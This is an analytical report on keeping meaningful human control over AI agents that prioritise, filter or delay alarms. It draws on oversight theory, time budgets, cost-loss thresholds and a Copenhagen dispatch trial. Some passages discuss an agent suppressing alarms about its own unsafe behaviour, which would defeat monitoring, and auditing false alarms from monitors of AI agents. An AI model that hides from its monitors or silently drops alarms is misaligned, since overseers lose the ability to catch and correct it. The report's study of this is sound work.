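# Meaningful human control over AI agents in time-critical decisions: what it requires, and where automated triage and routing should stop

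## What human control requires when a decision is urgent

A system is under meaningful human control when its behaviour responds to human reasons and an identifiable person understands the system, can change what it does and is responsible for it. Campaigners coined the phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons. Philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and hiring, and recently to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by planning and acting over many steps.

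Control is hardest to keep over time-critical decisions, which lose most of their value, or cause harm, if they come seconds, minutes or a few hours late. Such decisions usually begin with an alarm (security teams say "alert"), a signal meant to make a particular person act. When there are more alarms than people can answer, someone or something has to sort them by urgency (triage) and choose which person, team or machine receives each one (routing). An agent doing this work can prioritise alarms (change the order in which people see them), filter them (keep some from people altogether) or delay them (show them later). To filter or delay an alarm is to hold it back. The agent can err by passing on a false alarm, which has no real danger behind it, or by causing a missed case, a real danger that no person hears about.

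One proposal, the strict rule, would forbid an agent to prioritise, filter or delay any alarm meant for a person. The rule might protect human control, or it might undermine it by overwhelming people with unimportant alarms. That depends on what human control consists of and how it changes when people have only minutes to decide.

### From weapons to a general theory

According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the organisation Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and by 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons. In 2015, Horowitz and Scharre complained that the term had no settled definition and no clear route into practice, as Calvert notes in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025). Early accounts of the term did address timing.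 Roff and Moyes's 2016 requirements, which Calvert quotes, include "timely human action and a potential for timely intervention". Boardman and Butcher's 2019 definition, which Liu and Xu take up, refers to people making informed choices within an adequate time, and under either wording someone who can only object afterwards has no control.

Most later work builds on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They wanted to close the "responsibility gap", which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. From this account they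 derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterfactual test: a system tracks a reason exactly when it would behave differently if the reason were different. A thermometer, an example from *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022), tracks temperature because its mercury moves when the room warms, but it does not track humidity.

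An agent that passes some hospital monitor alarms to a nurse and drops others, based on which alarms nurses silenced in the past, may be tracking the nurses' irritation rather than the patients' danger. Nobody would notice until a dangerous alarm resembled the irritating ones. The example shows why it matters which reasons an agent tracks. Veluwenkamp has argued that these should be normative reasons, the considerations that really count for or against an action, rather than whatever motivates the people in charge. An agent can also track the immediate reasons for an action but miss the broader plan behind it. A self-driving car may brake and merge faultlessly yet fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly, an example Baum and colleagues take from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci.

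The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it, so that its effects can be traced back to someone. That person doesn't have to be operating the system at the time, so an engineer who set the alarm thresholds a year ago could satisfy the condition. The theory therefore allows control either by a person who is present when the alarm comes or by people who decided beforehand what would happen. Much of the disagreement about urgent decisions is over whether the second kind of control can replace the first.

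### Ability, authority and responsibility

Conditions this abstract give an engineer little to build from. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group drawn from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design, worked them into four properties that a design team could aim at:

- The system has an explicit domain of use with moral as well as technical limits. Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving works. The group would add the situations in which a system could operate but ought not to.
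- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A driver who thinks the car is in control, in a car whose software treats the driver as in control, is the standard example of what goes wrong.
- The relevant people have both the ability and the authority to control the system, in proportion to the responsibility they carry.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to decisions by people who know that they are responsible, which means logging choices about design and policy as well as choices made on the day.

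Ability and authority are where time comes in. The group borrows an ordering from Flemisch and co-workers in human factors research, which one can write as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to change, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. On this view, final authority is worth nothing without the ability to use it. That ability depends on having enough time, as well as skill, information and tools. A car that warns its driver only at the last second limits the driver's ability to steer to safety, even though the driver's authority over the wheel is unchanged. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs what the software recommends is in the same position.

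If nobody can give the person on duty more time in an emergency, responsibility has to move to people who did have time, such as those who designed the system, bought it or set its limits. Leaving responsibility with the person on duty creates what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do it.

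### What time pressure does to an overseer

A second body of work starts from the person instead of the system. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They intend the definition to cover time-critical decisions and give autonomous vehicles as an example. Laws increasingly require such oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see that she should), self-control (command of her own conduct) and fitting intentions (the will to do the job). How much knowledge or power she needs depends on the setting.

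Time pressure affects the four in different ways. Causal power ends at a definite moment. If a plant takes two minutes to shut down and the harm is one minute away, the operator has no power over the outcome, even though the shutdown button works.

Epistemic access declines more gradually. Understanding takes time, and a person who has too little time relies on the machine's summary. This exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, instead of checking for oneself. A missing alarm is worse than a wrong output because it gives nobody a reason to look, whereas somebody might doubt a wrong output they can see.

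In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found that approach ineffective and frustrating. They were supposed to catch errors in any grade, but had time to examine only a few properly. This is a small illustration, since grading is not an emergency and the study consisted of four workshops with a handful of people in each.

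Drunkenness or a seizure can remove a person's self-control, and long periods of monitoring also wear it down. Baum and colleagues list the symptoms in people who monitor automation, who lose attention and vigilance and start to see anomalies as normal. Fitting intentions suffer from alarm fatigue, which is the decline in people's response to alarms when most of them are false or need no action. Someone who has answered forty pointless alarms in a morning may still be able to answer the next one but no longer see why she should. A flood of alarms therefore threatens human control, and anyone writing a rule that bans filtering has to account for that.

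Some experimental evidence suggests that people feel the loss of these conditions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a study in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. These are feelings about responsibility reported after the crash, so they don't show how well anyone would have prevented it. They do suggest that giving someone oversight without a real choice fails even to make that person feel answerable.

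### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automated process by its relation to a loop of sensing and acting. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human over the loop, a newer term, a person sets the system's goals and limits before it acts and inspects the results later. Calvert reports a closely similar scheme for controlling weapons, proposed by Amoroso and Tamburrini, in which a human controls every critical event, monitors the system at all times, or confines it to a "box" in advance.

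The positions differ in how much human time they take during the emergency. Approval takes a full human decision in every case. Watching takes less, but it works only if the watcher can spot an error and override it before the action takes effect. Control from over the loop takes no human time during the emergency, which makes it tempting wherever the other two are too slow.

Baum and colleagues give the most developed defence of it. Their running example is a low-stakes triage agent that sorts a research-group leader's messages, drafts replies, declines meetings and escalates what needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each step, she might as well do the work herself. Instead, she writes what the paper calls a normative agenda, which states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should weigh, and when it must hand a case back to her.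 It must do so when the stakes are high, the case is novel, or uncertainty exceeds some threshold. She then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round.

The example also shows how this fails. Over a week, the agent declines meetings for reasons that are each sound (the slot has gone, the topic is marginal), but it mostly turns away students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Their supervisor would reject that pattern, but no single refusal brought it to her attention. She can correct it the following week. Inspecting how the agent handled alarms also helps only with later cases, and a patient whose alarm it misjudged may die before the revised agenda can help. Inspection also fails if the log omits the alarms that the agent held back.

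An agenda of this kind differs from an advance rule, which is a filter, delay or priority that people fixed, tested and approved before use. One example is a threshold below which a monitor raises no alert. Under an agenda, the agent still judges each case itself, within limits. Both belong over the loop, but people can test an advance rule against past cases and know what it will do with the next one.

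### Four stages, and why hiding an alarm is hard to place

Human factors researchers mostly describe how much of a task a machine has taken over using a scheme from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital, automation might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver the drug through an infusion pump. Each stage can be automated to different levels. When choosing an action, a system may list options, or pick one and go ahead unless a person vetoes it, or decide alone.

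The scheme gives workable meanings to four words that people use loosely when discussing AI in emergencies. For an agent, observing means gathering information, and recording means storing it where people can find it. Assisting means analysing the information or advising on a response while a person still chooses. Deciding means making a choice that takes effect without a person choosing.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* classifies alarms as support for analysis. It rates an alarm that names a specific critical situation as more automated than a simple master alarm, but a system supports decision making only when it also recommends a response. Filtering seems more modest, since the paper classifies it as support for gathering information, the earliest stage.

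That classification is misleading when the only person who could respond to a danger relies on the filter to learn of it. If the agent drops an alarm, she has no chance to decide what to do, and the outcome is the same as if she had decided to do nothing. Ranking changes little in a short queue, where someone reaches every alarm in time, but in a long queue the alarms at the bottom expire unread, which has the same effect as filtering them out.

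The concern is the agent's judgement in the individual case, rather than filtering as such. Every smoke detector ignores thin smoke, so in a sense it also decides who gets help. But people chose the threshold, tested it and can look it up, so the decision traces back to them. An agent that judges one alarm at a time makes a new decision with each, and nobody has approved that decision before it takes effect.

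A 2014 meta-analysis bears on whether it matters in practice if a function falls under analysis or choice. It pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to see how people performed when the automation worked and when it failed. Because most of the original reports lacked effect sizes, the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and computed rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51, from 16 experiments) but worse performance when the automation failed completely and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34, from nine). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther.

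Six of the experiments compared automation that stopped at analysis with automation that also chose or carried out actions. In these six, automation's correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and its correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The proposed explanation is that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so those who have stopped choosing are poorly prepared to start again.

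The −0.90 needs careful interpretation because the experiment-by-experiment values imply that it rests on only two of the six experiments, the two that measured performance after a breakdown. It measures how consistently the order ran one way, but it doesn't measure how much worse people did. Most participants across the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators in complex industrial settings, also doubt that models of stages and levels describe what operators do there at all.

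The breakdown experiments also don't cover dropped alarms. They tested people who had to take over a task, and nobody asks a person to take over when an agent has silently dropped an alarm. The closest measure in the meta-analysis is situation awareness, which counted, among other things, people's failures to respond when the automation had failed to alert them. Awareness fell as automation rose, but only weakly (−0.29). It fell in five experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two. The evidence therefore supports, with moderate confidence, keeping people involved in choosing actions. Treating the hiding of an alarm as a choice of action is an inference from what hiding does, and these experiments did not test it.

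### The time budget

All of this comes together in a quantity that one can sometimes measure. The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment at which action still helps. Whatever happens before the danger is averted has to fit inside it, including any time the agent spends making up its mind. A person on the spot has control only if

agent's delay + time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act ≤ time budget.

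Suppose a danger will cause harm 10 minutes after its first sign. The person on duty needs 1 minute to notice the alarm, 4 to diagnose the problem, 1 to decide and 2 to act. That takes 8 minutes, which leaves 2 to spare. If the agent waits 3 minutes to confirm the danger before raising the alarm, the person will finish acting 1 minute too late.

| Step completed | Alarm raised at once | Alarm raised after 3 minutes |
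|---|---|---|
| Notice | minute 1 | minute 4 |
| Diagnose | minute 5 | minute 8 |
| Decide | minute 6 | minute 9 |
| Act | minute 8 | minute 11 |

The harm comes at minute 10. The person still formally has the final say, and no one has overruled her, but the agent's delay has used up her 2 spare minutes and 1 minute that she needed, so she can no longer fully exercise her authority. If she takes the full 4 minutes to diagnose the problem, she will act too late. She could do it in 3, but in practice she would have to accept part of the agent's diagnosis without checking it, and the judgement would no longer be entirely her own.

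Checking an alarm uses up a person's time only when they have to wait for the result. It was reasonable for the agent to check, but it could have raised the alarm at once, marked it as unconfirmed, and kept checking. The result would then have arrived at minute 3, while she was still diagnosing and 2 minutes before she had to begin deciding.

The four minutes for a diagnosis will be an average, with some cases taking two and others seven, so a delay that leaves enough time on average will leave too little for the slower cases. Often nobody knows how much time is available until it has run out. Sometimes there is too little for any person to act. If the harm came after 5 minutes instead of 10, the 8 minutes of human work would not fit even with an instant alarm, and people could exercise control only beforehand.

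By the same arithmetic, passing every alarm to the operator can also make her act too late. Suppose a false alarm and a real one reach her at the same moment, and she opens the false one first. She spends 1 minute noticing it, 4 diagnosing it and 1 deciding to dismiss it. She turns to the real alarm at minute 6 and finishes with it at minute 14, 4 minutes too late. The false alarm delayed her twice as long as the cautious agent did. She could have acted in time by opening the real alarm first, but she would have needed a way to rank the two before diagnosing either.

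## The argument that an agent may raise an alarm but never hold one back

The strict rule forbids an agent to prioritise, filter or delay alarms, but still lets it monitor, keep records, add information to an alarm, and raise new alarms. The weaker rule also lets the agent mark an alarm as more urgent, but never lets it mark one as less urgent or hold one back. Both rules restrict only the agent's judgement in individual cases, so a hospital could keep the rules it has set in advance.

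The weaker rule only adds urgency, but when attention is limited, moving one alarm up delays the ones it passes. If ten alarms are waiting and each takes five minutes, moving the last to the front makes the other nine wait five minutes longer, and one of them may have had less than five minutes to spare. The strict rule doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since each new alarm the agent raises also takes up someone's time.

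Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, describes a design close to the weaker rule. KinyaMed is a triage system for messages that patients write in Kinyarwanda, and nobody has yet used it with patients. A layer of fixed terms runs before the model and can label a message "critical" regardless of the model's output. The database rejects any entry in which that layer has lowered the urgency. The list of terms is still empty because no clinician has validated one. The model sorts messages into critical, urgent and routine, so the system as a whole would break the strict rule. Messages that the model can't classify go above the urgent ones, because a lack of information about a case is not evidence that it is safe.

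Bayizere's project also encountered the weakness of penalising only one kind of error. Its first acceptance test measured the share of critical messages that the model labelled critical. One version scored 97% but labelled fewer than 1% of urgent messages correctly, because it called almost all of them critical. The test messages came from only nine sentences, so these figures are weak evidence of the model's quality, but the loophole is general. An agent that raises the priority of every message obeys the weaker rule but leaves people without a useful order for handling them.

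### Reasons for the rule

When an agent passes on a false alarm, the person who answers it finds nothing and knows the agent was wrong. But if the agent holds back a real alarm, nobody learns of the mistake until the harm appears, and perhaps not even then.

Learning theorists study this asymmetry as "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version in which a learner sees one apple after another and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one both count as mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only if it tastes it. A spam filter has the same problem, because users seldom check the mail it has blocked.

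Their results show that missing feedback can increase the number of mistakes a learner makes. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of alarm and only one kind is real. A learner that is told after every decision whether the alarm was real can identify the real kind after one mistake. If it is told only about the alarms it shows, it might permanently discard the real kind, and to avoid that it has to show many false ones. In the worst case, even the best such learner's mistakes grow with the square root of the number of alarms.

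An agent's mistakes also repeat. If one nurse tends to miss something, a colleague on the next shift may catch it, whereas copies of one agent on fifty wards all tend to miss the same things. This argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement, but Bayizere's project supplies a small example. Putting messages in capitals changed the predicted urgency of 31.5% of a sample of 200, so a patient who always types in capitals might meet the same error every time. The sample again came from nine sentences, and the cause of the changes is unclear. One correction can remove an error from every ward at once, but someone has to find the error first, and an alarm that nobody saw leaves little evidence of it.

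Another argument against letting an agent hold back alarms concerns responsibility. A nurse can't fairly answer for what followed an alarm she never received, because she couldn't have acted on it. But on Baum and colleagues' account, whoever set the agent's rules and limits is answerable for what it does, even if they weren't at fault, because they could have taken precautions earlier. If Baum and colleagues are right, someone does answer for the held-back alarm, although that person may have been asleep when the patient needed help. The argument therefore gives a reason not to blame the nurse, but it doesn't establish that the agent must not hold back alarms.

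The case for a ban is different when the alarm is about the agent's own conduct. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, includes among its core safety principles that a model should not hide from legitimate monitoring and should report its own unsafe behaviour to the appropriate people if they ask. An agent that can hold back alarms about itself could defeat that monitoring without intending to deceive, because the misjudgement that led it to act unsafely would also lead it to judge the alarm false.

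Such alarms do need sorting. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from automated monitors of AI agents, in four combinations of monitor and dataset. Between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms in each combination concerned safe behaviour. The paper's method keeps every alarm but puts the likely false ones first, so that auditors can clear them. Real alarms therefore move down the queue, which the strict rule would forbid. But a separate system does the sorting, and the agent under suspicion has no say in it. Banning an agent from handling alarms about itself therefore sacrifices little, and the danger of letting it do so is the strongest reason for the strict rule.

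### How rare a real alarm would have to be

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, c the cost of checking it, and M the cost of a missed case. If the agent shows the alarm, staff spend c. If it holds the alarm back, the expected loss is p × M. Holding back pays only if

p × M < c, which is the same as p < c / M.

Weather forecasters use the same reasoning to decide when to prepare for a storm. Their rule is to act whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on forecasting with AI, traces this rule to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. Pauker and Kassirer proposed a version for doctors, which *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* explains as choosing the action with the lowest expected cost.

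Suppose a check takes 5 staff-minutes and a missed case does harm equivalent to 50,000 staff-minutes, or about 830 hours. Holding back the alarm is then worthwhile only if p is below 5/50,000, or 1 in 10,000.

It takes a great deal of evidence to show that p is so small. Statisticians have a shortcut called the rule of three. If people review n held-back alarms and find that none was real, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The 3 arises because the chance of seeing no real alarm among n is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ, and this falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. To show that p is below 1 in 10,000, people would have to review about 30,000 held-back alarms and find every one empty. With a 5-minute check, the requirement grows in step with the cost of a miss:

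| Cost of a missed case, in staff-minutes | Holding back pays if p is below | Reviews needed, with no real alarm found |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 5,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

The reviews take 3M/c checks at a cost of c each, so they always cost 3M, as much as three missed cases. An organisation can avoid most of that expense by having the agent record which alarms it would have held back while staff answer every alarm as usual. If the agent recorded 100 alarms a day, the trial would last 300 days. Even if only 1 in 20,000 of those alarms were real, half the highest acceptable rate, the filter would have only about a 22% chance of passing, because the trial allows no real alarms among the 30,000 recorded.

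A clean result is only as reliable as the reviews behind it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which applies the rule of three to the side effects of treatments, warns that finding no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless, and asks how thoroughly the researchers looked. Staff who expect to find nothing in the held-back alarms may not look very hard. The alarms must also be separate pieces of evidence. Bayizere counted 17,942 test messages as nine observations because they were built from nine sentences, and 5,000 repeats of the same alarm from a loose sensor should be counted in a similar way. The count may have to restart when the agent changes. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, warn that a supplier's update can alter the errors a model makes, even when it improves the model overall.

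The agent also needs a reliable p for each alarm, because a low average can hide a minority of dangerous alarms. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) presents the cost-loss threshold as correct for perfectly calibrated probabilities, where events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. The researchers chose not to use that threshold directly in operation. The scores Yan and colleagues examined were much too rough to give a reliable p for each alarm. Real and false alarms were mixed throughout the ranking, and no cutoff separated them cleanly.

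*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in businesses, reports that a cutoff tuned to hit its target exactly on one sample of past cases tends to fail a stricter test on new ones. Its researchers therefore aim 5 percentage points above the target and freeze the cutoff before testing. That margin is 500 times the 1 in 10,000 at issue here.

People can also dispute how much weight each outcome should get. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) reports that its warning threshold depends heavily on the values given to lives, reconstruction and disrupted traffic, and should not serve as a universal recommendation. Anyone who thinks preventing a death justifies more than 830 hours of work will want a stricter threshold than 1 in 10,000.

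### Objections from overload and human error

A check takes five minutes of staff time when nothing else is waiting, but on a busy shift it also keeps someone from the next alarm. If each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making staff too late for a real alarm elsewhere, it adds an expected 50,000/1,000 = 50 staff-minutes to c, which rises from 5 to 55. The threshold then moves from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, and about 2,700 clean reviews would be enough. Holding back an alarm can therefore be justified on an overloaded ward, even though the same formula makes it almost indefensible on a quiet one.

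Tiredness is also a reason to hold back more alarms. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold at which one AI agent should hand a task to a senior one, and shows that handing over is worth less when the senior is less reliable. If a nurse worn down by false alarms recognises only half the real ones, showing her an alarm prevents half as much harm, so the threshold below which the agent should hold it back doubles.

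When too many alarms arrive, no rule can get them all answered. A person who spends 5 minutes on each can check 96 in an eight-hour shift. If 200 arrive and 10 are real, answering them in order of arrival leaves about 5 real ones unanswered. An agent that sorted them even slightly better than chance would, on average, leave fewer. The strict rule can't prevent those misses, because under it alarms are still answered in order of arrival.

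Security engineers design around such limits. *Escalate or Close* (2026) studies a system in which a fast model closes each web request as harmless, reports it as an attack, or escalates it to a slower model. Each harmless request it escalates takes up the slower model's time, so the researchers fix in advance the share of harmless traffic that may be escalated. If the fast model reads only a copy of the traffic, an attack it wrongly closes has already reached the application and can be discovered only afterwards.

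Philips' *The promise of AI agents in acute care* applies similar thinking to hospitals. The company, which makes hospital equipment and so has a commercial interest in the idea, cites studies in which only 5% to 13% of acute-care alarms needed clinical action. It imagines an agent that examines device data and camera images before an alarm reaches the nurse. Such an agent would have to be selective about which alarms it held back. If 5% of alarms need action, the average alarm's chance of needing it is 500 times the 1 in 10,000 threshold, although missing one of those alarms would often do far less harm than losing 50,000 staff-minutes.

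A defender of the strict rule can answer that people may still reduce the alarm load by setting rules in advance. The vendor First Watch's documentation, *Alarms notifications*, describes suppressing non-critical notices during maintenance windows and approved activities. But people also make mistakes when they filter alarms. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) reports that operators of a particle accelerator had to remember for themselves which alarms they had bypassed. One operator forgot a bypass until noticing something irregular in the system.

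People also misjudge individual cases. An article from INFORMS (2026), an operations research society, reports that people assigned the exact emergency triage level in 59% of cases and a language model did so in 56%. The model rated only 2% of cases as less urgent than they were. *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of an agent that monitors patients remotely, describes a patient with blood pressure of 172/117 whom most clinicians would only have kept under observation. The agent called the case an emergency, following an instruction to choose the higher level when an immediate risk is uncertain but possible. Both independent reviewers agreed with the agent.

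A single case can't establish how often an agent is right when clinicians are wrong. But it bears on the choice between the two rules, because the weaker rule would have let the agent raise that patient's priority and the strict rule would not. Much of the overload objection also favors the weaker rule over the strict one. When an urgent alarm is buried under others, raising its priority may solve the problem without hiding anything. But the weaker rule doesn't help if the problem is that 190 false alarms interrupt people all day.

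Some would rather let agents filter alarms once they have proved reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. A permanent ban on holding back alarms would rule that out, however good an agent's record became. The rule of three shows how long a record an agent would need before it could filter alarms.

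### Designs that might make holding back safer

One design keeps the agent off the alarm's path. The device sends its alarm straight to a person, and the agent reads a copy and adds comments, so a failure of the agent can't stop the alarm. This is reasoning from several designs that separate an AI from the controls around it:

- Wei and Shu, in a conceptual argument about military AI, would keep routing, escalation thresholds and logs outside the model and under the operator's ownership.
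- Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls for automated monitors that can halt an agent or escalate to people, while conceding that poorly calibrated monitors may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.
- *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), written for an experiment at CERN, starts with an assistant that can read measurements and alarm histories but can't carry out any control action.

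Amigo's *Runtime safety*, documentation for a commercial agent, describes the opposite arrangement, in which the agent judges safety as part of its ordinary reasoning and no independent subsystem makes up for missing escalation instructions.

A separate path doesn't reduce overload, since every alarm still arrives. As a compromise, the agent may hold an alarm while it checks, but a timer sends the alarm to a person when the time runs out. First Watch's documentation describes a related mechanism for alarms that people have already received, which go to a supervisor if nobody acknowledges them. Gomes, in *When Not to Trust the AI*, describes a soft timer of roughly 90 seconds for non-emergency intake on a dispatch phone line. Extending the idea to alarms an agent is holding is again this report's own inference. The timer must run outside the agent and be shorter than the time people can spare,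 which was 2 minutes in the time-budget example. Bayizere's system has a cruder safeguard, which tells staff to triage by hand if the model times out.

Logs let people reconstruct what the agent did, provided they include the alarms it held back. Matusek, in *Responsible AI in Security*, similarly says that security search tools should make clear why they did not return a result as well as why they did. Logs are useful only if someone reads them, so designers pair them with sampled review, in which people check a random selection of the cases the agent closed. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) offers a method from apple-tasting research, an algorithm that randomly picks some of the items it would have passed over and checks them anyway. The researchers ran it separately for different kinds of decision and made it check more often where one outcome was much rarer than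 the other.

Sampling finds common errors much more easily than rare ones. If an agent closes 30,000 alarms and staff check 1 in 100, they review 300. If they find no real alarms among those, they can conclude only that fewer than 1 in 100 of the closed alarms were real, which would still allow almost 300 missed cases. At the same sampling rate, the agent would have to close 3 million alarms before staff could show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 were real.

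The remaining safeguard is that only people can give the "all clear". *Decision authority*, a developer's account of an emergency dashboard, says a wrong all clear is the failure that can kill someone. The AI gathers and compares reports, but people decide when to lift an evacuation or declare an incident over. The software won't show an evacuation as lifted unless at least two sources agree and one of them is official. Bayizere applies the same caution to individual patients by never letting the system tell them they can wait.

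How much this safeguard protects depends on what counts as an all clear, because closing an alarm also amounts to declaring that nobody needs help. If people have to approve every closure, they again have to check every alarm. If they approve only the end of an evacuation or a major incident, the agent can still close the alarm that would have alerted them to a new incident.

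## Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen, where an AI listened and warned

From September 2018 to the end of 2019, Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested an AI system that listened to calls while a dispatcher talked to the caller. When the conversation suggested a cardiac arrest, the system showed a warning on the dispatcher's screen, which the dispatcher could ignore. It could not close, reorder or hold back a call. Even the strict rule allows an agent to do this much. The service ran the test as a randomised trial, so the results give some measure of how much such warnings help.

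During a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood. A dispatcher who recognises one can talk the caller through chest compressions (part of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) until an ambulance arrives. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes survival as unlikely after 15 minutes without CPR, and every minute before that lowers the chances. Region Hovedstaden, the regional authority, estimated in slides about the project that its area had some 1,300 arrests a year, and that neither the caller nor the emergency line recognised about 230 of them.

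### What the warnings changed

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial. Every second, the model re-estimated the chance of a cardiac arrest from everything the caller and dispatcher had said so far. Once the estimate passed a fixed threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher a warning or suppressed it. Dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician at once if they accepted a warning.

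The draw covered 5,242 calls. The researchers removed every call where a national registry showed no arrest, and some others, such as those where CPR had begun before the call. That left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Warning shown | Warning suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests that dispatchers recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
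| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

Dispatchers who saw the warning recognised 2.6 percentage points more of the arrests, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .15), and they did not recognise them any faster.

The trial leaves open whether the warnings helped. The researchers had planned it around a 10-point improvement, the gap between the model and the dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers without warnings already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the warnings could have added at most 9.5 points. The counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +7 points for the improvement, so the warnings may have done nothing or may have prevented most of the missed arrests. The same dispatchers handled calls with and without warnings, so anything they learned from the warnings could have improved their work on the other calls and hidden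 part of the benefit.

The result on speed is clearer. The warning came on average 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. The margin of error on the comparison of times is about 15 seconds either way, so dispatchers almost certainly did not gain the full 20 seconds.

Removing the false alarms after randomisation did not favour either group, because what the dispatcher's screen showed had no effect on whether a patient's heart had stopped, and dispatchers could not recognise an arrest that had not happened. But the model was right in all 654 remaining calls, so the comparison measures the benefit of correct warnings but not any harm from the 4,283 false ones. Dispatchers may have sent ambulances unnecessarily or spent time on needless questions. Comparing how the two groups responded to false alarms would have shown how often dispatchers followed bad advice.

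The trial included only calls in which the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, so it can't show whether dispatchers become less vigilant when the model detects none. Dispatchers in the trial had little reason to rely on a blank screen, since it could mean the model had found nothing, the system had suppressed a warning, or the software was down. In routine use, a blank screen would usually mean the model had found nothing, and dispatchers could start to rely on it too much (automation bias).

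The software was often down because its servers were too small for the load, and it processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 calls. Blomberg and colleagues report that the gaps were spread evenly across times of day, dispatchers, and calls with and without an arrest, so they shouldn't have distorted the comparison. But they would have mattered a great deal if anyone had depended on the model.

### If the model had decided

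The processed calls included 1,110 arrests. The model flagged 85.0% of them and the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But only 17.8% of the model's warnings were right, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' suspicions.

Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if every warning had automatically triggered the full response of an ambulance and a physician, the service would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%, or roughly three a day in an area of 1.8 million people. The increase is smaller than the number of false alarms suggests because dispatchers had sent a full response anyway in almost two-thirds of them.

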